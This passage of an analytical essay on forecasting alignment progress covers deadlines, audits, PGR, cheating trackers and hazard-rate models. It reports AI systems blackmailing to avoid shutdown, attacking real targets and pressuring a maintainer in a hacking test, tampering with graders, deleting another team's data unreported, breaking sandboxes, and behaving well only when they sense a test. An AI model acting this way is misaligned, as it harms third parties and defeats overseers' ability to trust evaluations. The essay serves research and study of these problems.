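The inputs were weak too. The mean of 2037 came from a handful of people, most of whom had never considered the question, and Apart itself called it optimistic. Apart then used its result to reduce an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. That estimate, about 29%, was the average of answers from 24 people, which ranged from almost zero to 90%. But many of those people would already have allowed for the chance that someone solves alignment in time, so Apart may have counted that chance twice.

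The Metaculus community considered the question directly and, according to the site's *AI safety and timelines*, was not hopeful that anyone would solve alignment, or find another way to control AI, before the first AGI. Apart got a more encouraging answer by combining the same community's AGI forecast with a date from the whiteboard.

### An aim for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two dates for progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach, by 2027, the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035, researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

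The goals overlap, but the second is harder. A tool could detect most problems in the models of 2027 and still miss a rare, well-hidden tendency to deceive in a much more capable model. Amodei described the first as his company's goal and the second as his own bet, so his forecast for the second could still be right even if the company misses the first.

He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. If he was right about both this and the full diagnostic tool, the tool would arrive three to nine years after the systems for which it was most needed. For this reason, he wanted export controls on chips and more researchers working on interpretability. He hoped the controls would give the United States a lead of a year or two, and that it could use part of that time to work on safety.

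Amodei had reason for optimism because researchers had learned in the previous year to trace a model's reasoning and pick out millions of the concepts inside it. But although Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, he thought even a small one might contain a billion or more. He expected every advance to help, and wrote that interpretability was "not an all-or-nothing matter".

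*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post prompted by Amodei's essay, disagrees with him about how much interpretability can do. Its author once believed it could provide a highly reliable safeguard for powerful systems, but no longer does. If the post is right, the method Amodei is counting on may never reliably show whether a model is deceiving people, however many of the model's concepts researchers identify.

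Others have also made his bet sound firmer than it was. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists cites his essay for the claim that "AI companies project" a wait of 5–10 years, though the bet was one executive's.

### Surveys and forecasting sites

Surveys reach researchers who would never publish a date, though the questions are usually about something else. In the most relevant survey, by the company AE Studio, about 125 alignment researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). One statement was that current alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". More than 60% agreed, at least somewhat, that they supported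 pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

Still, respondents were significantly more optimistic about making real progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. Most also didn't expect AGI within five years, though they thought most of their colleagues did. The field was therefore less pessimistic, and expected AGI later, than its own members believed.

They were also less enthusiastic about having AI solve the problem than about interpretability or tests of what models can do. OpenAI's four-year goal, the field's most famous deadline, relied on having AI solve the problem. Berg and colleagues suspect that interpretability and testing were popular partly because people can make visible progress on them quickly, though such progress may not solve the problem.

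The sample has limits. AE Studio recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong, a web forum where people often discuss AI risk, and fewer than half had worked in the field for two years or more. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* says the company gave $40 to charity for each respondent with current funding for alignment research, and lists donations for 93 people. But 18% of the sample led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and the respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

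*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an older survey of people working on AI safety and strategy, reports average answers of roughly 30% and 40% to two questions about the risk, with medians of 20% and 30%. Concern is also common among AI experts outside the field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78% of the experts he surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Neither result gives a date, and someone who puts the risk at 30% could expect alignment to be solved in five years or in fifty.

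More recently, the research group CaML has started polling alignment researchers and forum readers monthly, beginning with a panel of 15 researchers for one set of questions. One reader declined to answer because he found the questions too vague. He wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions. He suggested making each question precise enough for the forecasting site Metaculus.

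Metaculus asks forecasters what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient, which comes close to measuring expected readiness. The median forecast was 30.6% in July 2025 (Metaculus, *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029*, 2025) and 19.8% by June 2026. Forecasters became more pessimistic as 2029 got closer, and because the wording and target year stayed the same, this comparison is cleaner than most of the others here. But only 33 people had made a forecast in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and the middle half of the 2025 forecast ran from about 16% to 52%, so a few newcomers could have caused much of the fall.

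Some insiders have instead become much more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reports. He made the new estimate assuming no further progress on alignment. He is impressed by how well aligned current models are, and by the prospect of using trusted AI to supervise more capable AI. On his view, most of the necessary work is already done. But Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, thinks the crucial problem is still overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet been able to test.

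### How closely the dates resemble fusion's

| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast date | Remaining time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wentworth | Working paradigm | about 2026 | about 5 years | Largely gave up hope of a shared one in 2024 |
| 2022 | London workshop | Alignment solved | 2037 | 15 years | Not yet due |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Core challenges of superintelligence alignment solved | mid-2027 | 4 years | Disbanded the team in 2024 |
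| 2025 | Amodei | Interpretability detects most model problems | 2027 | about 2 years | Falling due |
| 2025 | Amodei | "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | 5–10 years | Not yet due |

None of these forecasters later gave a new date for the same milestone, so there is no way to calculate how far the first date slipped, and by the strict definition none of these goals has receded. Comparing different rows doesn't measure slippage either, because different people were forecasting different things. For example, the gap between the workshop's 2037 and OpenAI's 2027 doesn't mean the expected date became ten years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

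For the two oldest goals in the table that have come due, or nearly so, the forecaster gave up rather than set a later date. Fusion officials usually announced new dates, perhaps because they had to keep asking governments for money to build very expensive machines, whereas a company can quietly drop a goal and an individual researcher can change his mind. Counting only revised dates would therefore make alignment look more punctual than it is. But an abandoned date isn't always a technical failure. OpenAI's team lost its leaders and, by its members' accounts, never got the resources it was promised. In that respect its date resembles those in the 1976 fusion plan. Wentworth's case is better evidence that the research itself was harder than expected, though he was only one researcher with an unusual approach.

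Alignment dates also differ from fusion dates in how people choose them. Leike picked four years partly because a solution would still be useful then if AI advanced quickly. Amodei set a goal for 2027, the year by which he thought extremely powerful AI might exist, but he bet that the research would really mature several years later. Deadlines based on when researchers need an answer will tend to move earlier as AI speeds up, even if the research hasn't become easier. Researchers will then often miss them, but that is weak evidence that they misjudged the difficulty.

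The claim that insiders are too optimistic fits alignment only in part. Most of AE Studio's respondents did not think the field was on track. People who publish dates are probably more hopeful than their colleagues, because someone who expects the work to take far too long, or to fail, has less reason to give a date. Leike was one of the more hopeful ones. In 2023 he told Filan that alignment seemed "very tractable" and that he had become significantly more optimistic over the previous two years. A list of published dates can therefore make a field look overconfident even when most of its members are not.

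Five years is also too short a record to rule out a fusion-like pattern. Between 1976 and 1980, the date for the American demonstration fusion plant slipped by only half a year for each year that passed, so anyone judging at the time would have expected the plant to be late but still getting closer. The large slip came with the 1990 plan.

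## Is there a measure of progress in alignment?

The predicted dates for fusion power slipped for decades, but physicists could measure their progress by tracking the triple product. Alignment researchers have no measure as well established. Still, Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that progress had become measurable in several parts of the field, and he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His case rests mostly on a method in which AI models test one another.

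### Automated auditing

In automated auditing, one AI model (the auditor) tries to steer another (the target, which the developer wants to assess) into misbehaving. Researchers first give the auditor a scenario. The target might be told that it is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or that its operators will shut it down unless it harms someone. The auditor then interacts with the target, and a third model reads the whole exchange and scores it for faults such as deception or helping with a crime. Researchers repeat this over many scenarios and compare the target's average score with those of earlier models.

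Leike calls this very imperfect, but the best overall measure of alignment anyone has. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than May's Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Fixed sets of test questions and users' impressions also suggested improvement. Some of the fixes were simple. To stop models from resorting to blackmail when they faced shutdown, Anthropic added some training examples and practice tasks aimed at that kind of behaviour. The rate of blackmail fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

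By April 2026 the scores had little room left to improve. Anthropic's judge scores models from 1 (best) to 10. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperating with misuse and 1.03 for going along with deception. A later model can hardly beat 1.03, however much better aligned it is. Researchers can write harder scenarios, but then they can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

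Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, according to *Section 4a* of the same summary. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its tasks and does harm h each time, the expected harm per task is p × h. An audit score mostly reflects p. If p halves while h triples, the score improves even though the expected harm rises by half.

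An outside test soon gave a rough check on what these scores predict. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The next month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. For instance, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

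The audit wasn't necessarily wrong. The exercise ran with internet access and without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general releases, so conditions were unlike ordinary use. Anthropic had also warned in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The model's internal activity suggested that it knew these actions were transgressive. But nobody would have guessed from the overall score that a fifth of the runs in a hacking exercise would involve such behavior. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty from incidents in cyber tests.

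### Performance gap recovered

Auditors look for bad behaviour, whereas performance gap recovered (PGR) measures whether a supervisor can get good work out of a model that knows more than the supervisor does. Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a superintelligence, so researchers use a weak model in place of the people. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which came from the OpenAI team with the four-year goal.

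The researchers first train the weak model on correct answers and record its score. They then have it answer new questions, and train a strong model on those answers, mistakes included. Finally they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. PGR is the share of the gap between the weak score and the ceiling that the strong model closes under weak supervision:

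PGR = (score under weak supervision − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60, the strong model scores 72 after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80. PGR is then (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means flawed supervision worked as well as correct answers would have.

Burns and colleagues found that strong models could recover more than half the gap on some ordinary language tasks, but typically only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is discouraging because developers rely on that kind of prediction to train assistants.

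PGR can look impressive when little has changed. If the weak model scores 60 and the ceiling is only 62, a score of 61.5 gives a PGR of 0.75 for an improvement of 1.5 points. A worse problem is that researchers need correct answers to calculate the ceiling, but they are preparing for tasks on which nobody has them. They have to assume that a method with a high PGR on questions they can mark will also work on questions they can't. The strong models in these experiments also had no incentive to mislead their supervisors, so a method could reach a PGR of 0.9 with them and still fail completely with a model that withheld correct answers.

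### Counting bad behaviour

A simpler approach is to give models tasks in which they could cheat and count how often they do. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

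| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are easier to interpret than a judge's score out of ten, and the differences are too large to be noise. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide different faults. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The developer could probably track down a fault confined to one scenario, but occasional cheating in all of them would be much harder to fix.

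Measured rates of cheating also vary widely with who measures it and what they count it as a share of. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites an audit by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one set of hacking tasks. Another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks, checked every attempt individually, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The models succeeded 41.5% of the time, so this is about 15% of all attempts. That figure is more comparable to NIST's, but is still about fifty times higher.

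Kouremetis then tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the sternest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, his overall measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Some of the cheating also changed from looking up solutions online to probing the computers that ran the test, so an auditor who counted only web searches would have overestimated the improvement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's own evaluations of what models can do.

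An agent's rate of cheating when it works alone may not hold when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. When given a new problem and no record of what teammates had done, 70% of the agents that had seen a successful cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat.

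Anthropic also measures a behavior closer to a loss of control. Its researchers put a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it, and record how often it uses files or credentials from outside. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which came out five months later and is better at hacking, did it in 3.1%, about the same as Opus 5.5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

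Most of these tests involve low stakes. The reason to care about them is the assumption in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This is plausible, since a model that ignores boundaries to finish a chore may well ignore more important ones. It is much less safe to assume that a model that doesn't cheat on these tasks has no larger problems. A model waiting for a real chance to gain power would have little reason to cheat at tidying a disk, and might score 0%.

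### Tests that models recognise

All these measures of behaviour depend on models acting the same way in tests as in use. But evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model acts. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the tests and then misbehave after release.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity to check each audit transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that an early version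 of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two results don't conflict, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test without changing what it does.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share q of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves at rate p in the rest. Researchers would then observe

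observed rate = (1 − q) × p

Dividing the observed rate by 1 − q gives p. For the 3.1% observed in Anthropic's sandbox test, p is about 5.4% if q is 0.43, only a seventh of the rate for Mythos 5. If q is 0.96, p is about 78%, twice the rate for Mythos 5. Both are worst cases, and both use values of q from a different test. A model may also behave the same whether or not it suspects anything. But whether Mythos 5.2 is a great improvement or none at all depends on how much its suspicions affect its behaviour. Anthropic's system card, cheema complains, offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect.

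Researchers can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal activity that represents being in a test and then running the test again. When Anthropic tried this on Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour got slightly worse. The same intervention increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

Leike has evidence that test awareness explained little of the improvement in 2025. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of tests. If awareness had been producing the good scores, removing the data should have made them worse, but the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. From this and estimates based on the model's internal activity, Leike guessed that awareness had some effect, but a minor one compared with the real progress.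 He added that he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

This is good evidence about Opus 4.5, but that model is now a year old. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. When AISI replayed the hacking exercise that had gone wrong with Mythos 5, newer Claude models attacked real targets less often but also mentioned being in a test more often. Developers can't credit all of that improvement to alignment until they can separate its effect from that of test awareness.

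### Gliders and the moon

Even an accurate measure of progress may not measure readiness. In *The Plan*, Wentworth accepted that researchers could invent proxies for alignment and improve them, but doubted that this would bring them much closer to the real goal. He made the point with a comparison to gliders. Engineers can measure a glider's range and keep extending it, but it will never reach the moon because it needs air to fly.

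He made a related point about fitting curves to data. Researchers could measure some property across many existing networks and find a formula that predicts it well. The formula would probably work until someone built a network unlike those in the data, which engineers do constantly. To rely on the formula for such networks, researchers would have to know why the property arises.

How much this matters depends on the goal. The Wright brothers learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders, which prepared them very well for powered flight but would have been poor preparation for space. Leike's goal, an AI that can do his team's research, would probably resemble current models in many ways, so good scores on current models are relevant to it. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, and Leike doesn't dispute that.

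All of the measures rely at some point on what he calls "easy mode", in which people can still follow what models do. People have to recognise misbehaviour to check a judge's verdicts, and they need the correct answers to calculate PGR. Progress has been much slower on hard tasks that nobody can grade reliably. Leike's team worked on supervising such tasks for a good part of 2025 without getting far. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the tasks they had grades for, so their methods had nothing to improve. Meanwhile, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from AISI, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

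### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. It measured capability by combining each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score. Many safety benchmarks closely tracked that score, including a popular test of truthfulness. Others, such as tests of whether a model flatters its users, did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, safety got worse as capability rose. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

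The models in that study are long obsolete, but the finding influenced later tests. Ren and another group of colleagues built one such test, the *MASK Benchmark* (2025), to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, asked again under pressure to lie, and counted how often it contradicted its first answer. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty.

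Results from 2026 are mixed on whether alignment scores follow capability. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, as one would expect if alignment scores mostly followed capability. But Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's cheaper Sol cheated almost as rarely as its flagship, Astra. Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cheating may therefore depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

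A score that rises with capability has some value, because a more capable model may be better at working out what people want. But it can't show readiness, because the threshold for it rises with capability too.

### A target and a theory

The triple product has a known target value and a theory that ties it to success. None of the alignment measures comes with both.

Automated auditing has no target score that would show alignment is solved. Even the best possible score doesn't show this. Anthropic's models have scored essentially zero on blackmail since September 2025, and Leike still calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. There is also no theory for predicting from an audit what a model will do once its work is too advanced for the judge to follow. Developers' other risk assessments have a similar gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic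 compares its models' biology results with a danger threshold without making clear which result would have crossed it. He thinks most of the company's decisions are good anyway, but that they are based on "vibes".

PGR does have a natural target of 1, where the weak supervisor's mistakes no longer reduce the stronger model's performance. But researchers have no theory that gives them a principled reason to expect that a method that works when a small model supervises a larger one will also work when people supervise a superintelligence.

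A developer can sometimes set a target for a behaviour rate based on how much harm it is willing to accept. If its agents do a million tasks a year, cheat in 0.8% of them, and cause $100 of damage each time, the damage comes to $800,000 a year, and the developer can decide whether that is tolerable. For a catastrophe, the tolerable rate is so low that testers can't confirm it by counting failures. If they see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model would attempt something catastrophic less than once in a million tasks, they would need about three million clean runs. Those runs would also have to resemble real use so closely that the model couldn't tell the difference. There is also no theory linking a model's behaviour in tests to its behaviour when it could actually take over.

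Alignment researchers are roughly where fusion physicists would have been if they had known that hotter, denser fuel was better but not how hot or dense it had to be. The physicists could have set a new record every year, but anyone predicting when fusion power would arrive would still have had to guess how many more records it would take.

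## Would an unbiased forecaster's date recede too?

A forecast date can slip year after year without any bias, so a string of missed dates does not prove that the forecasters were too optimistic. Each year that passes without a solution rules out some of the early dates a forecaster had allowed for, and the remaining dates are later on average. How far the forecast should move depends on what the forecaster initially believed about the problem's difficulty.

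### Three honest forecasts

Let S(t) be the chance that a problem is still unsolved after t years of work. A forecaster who gives the median date is naming the point at which that chance will have halved, so the remaining time R satisfies

S(t + R) = S(t) / 2

Suppose that the only news each year is that nobody has solved the problem yet.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that each year there is the same chance that someone solves the problem, given that it is still unsolved. If that chance is 3.5%, the probability that the problem is still unsolved halves about every 20 years, whether work began last year or a century ago. The forecaster will keep saying "20 years" for as long as the problem is unsolved, as in the fusion joke, without making a mistake.

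Under a power law, S(t) falls in proportion to t to the power −a, which gives

R = t × (2^(1/a) − 1)

With a = 1, R equals t. A problem that has gone unsolved for 20 years is forecast to take another 20, and if it is still unsolved after 40, another 40, so the forecast date moves back two years each year. A larger value of a shortens the wait, but the date still moves back 2^(1/a) years each year, which is always more than one.

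With a normal distribution, by contrast, the expected wait shrinks even as the expected date recedes. Apart Research used one with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years for the date of solving alignment. In 2022, a forecaster who believed in it would have expected to wait about 16 more years. If alignment stays unsolved, the expected wait falls to 12 years in 2027, 7 in 2037 and 4 in 2047. The expected date slips by 13 years between 2022 and 2047.

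The table applies all three assumptions to alignment, counting its age from 2001, when Yudkowsky published an early work on building friendly AI.

| Still unsolved in | Constant hazard of 3.5% | Power law with a = 1 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 years (2042) | 21 years (2043) | 16 years (2038) |
| 2027 | 20 years (2047) | 26 years (2053) | 12 years (2039) |
| 2037 | 20 years (2057) | 36 years (2073) | 7 years (2044) |
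| 2047 | 20 years (2067) | 46 years (2093) | 4 years (2051) |
| Slip per year | 1 | 2 | 0.2, rising to 0.7 |

Under the first two assumptions, alignment recedes even though the forecaster is unbiased. Those two forecasts are only a year apart in 2022, so it would be hard to tell from one date which assumption a forecaster was using, but by 2047 they are 26 years apart. The choice of assumption also affects how much we could expect a pause of a given length to achieve.

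The dates for the American demonstration fusion plant roughly fit the power law. Counting from 1951, fusion research was 25 years old in 1976, when the reference case put the plant 22 years away, and 39 years old in 1990, when the plant was expected in 35 years. The 1980 date fits less well, since the field was 29 years old and the plant was expected in 20 years. The rough fit may be a coincidence, because the planners based their dates on budgets and machines rather than the age of their field.

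An unbiased forecaster's date can recede in most years, as long as the average change is zero. Roger Dearnaley, who has followed AI safety since 2009, writes in *How hard a problem is alignment?* that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own future updates. He noticed that his estimates of the danger from AI had mostly been falling, and wondered whether he had started out too pessimistic. But the rule limits the average change, not how often the changes go each way. With a constant hazard of 3.5% a year, the mean date (as opposed to the median) is about 28.6 years away. Over the coming year, there is a 96.5% chance that it moves back by one year, and a 3.5% chance that someone solves the problem, 27.6 years earlier than expected. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out exactly. Anyone who looks only at unsolved problems will see just the one-year delays.

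### Where a power law could come from

Things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer than newer things do, a pattern called the Lindy effect. For example, a book in print for 300 years will probably outlast one in print for three. Similarly, a problem that has long been unsolved may stay unsolved for longer than a newer one.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this can happen even if the hazard rate never changes, as long as the forecaster doesn't know what it is. Suppose every rate from zero up to some maximum K seems equally likely. Averaging over all of them gives

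S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

After a while the exponential term hardly matters and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), which is a power law with a = 1. Each year without success is evidence against the higher rates, so the forecaster expects a longer wait and concludes that the problem was probably hard all along, not that it has become harder.

The result can hold even when researchers are getting closer. Suppose the hazard rate rises in proportion to the time spent, so that success is twice as likely in year 20 as in year 10, but nobody knows how high it was at the start. Ord's calculation then gives a power law with a = 2, and the remaining time still grows by about 0.4 years each year.

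This effect eventually fades if the forecaster is sure that the rate is above some minimum. For example, a forecaster who is certain that the yearly chance of solving alignment is at least 3% should never expect to wait more than about 23 years. The effect also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as people's risk of death does in later life.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same power law, with a = 1, from little more than the assumption that he was seeing a thing at a random point in its life. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, he predicted that it would last another 2.66 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critical assessment of his rule, objects that such successes are too easy. For the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, Gott's 95% range ran from about 3 to 4,800 more years, and almost anyone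 could give a correct range that wide. The rule is bolder in giving high probabilities to very long futures, such as a 1 in 20 chance that *Nature* lasts more than another 2,337 years. Real things also have their own time scales. A journal, for example, might have to survive its first few years and then its founders' retirement.

This criticism applies to alignment too. The field's age is some evidence about how much longer the work will take, but it would be strange to ignore what people know about the work itself.

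### How hard alignment might be

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the computer science question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a similar range without committing to any part of it, and warns that if alignment is practically unsolvable, this might not become apparent until very powerful systems exist.

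Dearnaley tried to place alignment on Olah's scale by counting the years of full-time work people had put into each problem. He got most of his figures by asking AI models for rough estimates.

| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700–1900 |
| Apollo, with the rocketry that led to it | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
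| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 2001–2026 |

He then compared how far each field had progressed after a similar amount of work. After 3,600 person-years, around 1870, engineers had good safety valves and much of the theory of heat, though most of the detailed work was still ahead of them. By 10,000 person-years they were close to finished. Dearnaley thinks few alignment researchers would describe their field that way. Rocketry had received a similar amount of work between 1945 and 1954, when rockets flew about 200 miles and crashed, and most informed observers would have thought a moon landing was at least decades away. He thinks alignment is further along than rocketry was then. He concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe but easier than Apollo.

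The comparison is clever but not very reliable. The estimates for alignment differ by a factor of more than seven, and two of the AI models gave ranges that didn't overlap. Person-years also don't measure difficulty very well. P versus NP has taken fewer of them than steam engine safety, but only because so few people can work on it and nobody has found the right idea. If alignment needs an idea like that, most of the effort so far may not count towards the total. Dearnaley doubts that it does, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions, but he can't rule it out.

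Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also thinks that Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible. He would put alignment at the easy end only if developers just had to train away faults they could readily detect, which he expects they could do. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to his post, disagrees even about this easier case, arguing that governments and AI developers aren't taking the risk of extinction seriously enough.

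### From effort to dates

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt studied what to expect from problems like this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should seem more than 30% likely to contain the problem's true difficulty. Alignment seems to pass this test, or come close, because many researchers can't rule out that it is as easy as making steam engines safe or as hard as Apollo, which took more than a hundred times as much work.

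Cotton-Barratt argues that people who know nothing about the scale of a problem should use a power law. But his power law is in effort, not time. After z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is a/z.

This makes a great deal of difference to the dates. If the same number of people work on a problem every year, effort and time are interchangeable and the date recedes as in the table of forecasts. But Dearnaley cites an estimate that the alignment field grows by about 20% a year. If the total work done so far also grows at a steady rate g, the power law in effort turns into a constant hazard rate in time, and the median remaining time is

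R = ln 2 / (a × ln(1 + g))

With g = 20%, success is always about four years away if a = 1, and about 19 years away if a = 0.2. So a field that knows nothing about the difficulty of its problem, but keeps growing, could honestly forecast success the same number of years away every year, as in the joke about fusion. If the growth stopped, the date would start to recede faster. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to work out the value of a from first principles, and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have already solved.

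He also considers a forecaster who can name a maximum difficulty. Suppose a problem will take at most 100 years of steady work, and each doubling of the work up to that limit is equally likely to solve it. After 4 years without success, the median wait is 16 years. After 25 years, the median wait is 25 years, but after 64 years it is back down to 16. The goal recedes for the first quarter of the maximum time and then gets closer. A receding date in a young field therefore doesn't mean it will recede forever.

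A normal distribution better suits work whose steps people already know, like installing the last sections of ITER. If we used one for alignment, someone who found the problem still unsolved in 2047 should expect a solution within about four years, simply because it was overdue. That seems far too confident for a problem that might be as hard as Apollo.

Knowing more about how hard alignment is would justify a narrower forecast. Dearnaley guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. If he is right, and the work so far amounts to about 10,000 person-years, the middle of his range, a field growing 20% a year would finish in about 9 to 13 years, between 2035 and 2039. He thinks this is probably too slow and wants the field to grow 50% a year. But he says his percentages are a gut feeling. If alignment instead takes as much work as Apollo did, 20% annual growth would finish it around 2058.

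None of these dates allow for the far end of Olah's scale, where alignment is impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives that a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 3.5% chance of success each year. The median remaining wait starts at 23 years, then rises to 27 after 20 years without success and to 37 after 40. After about 62 years, the forecaster should put the chance that nobody will ever succeed at 50%. The date recedes even though the original forecast was unbiased.

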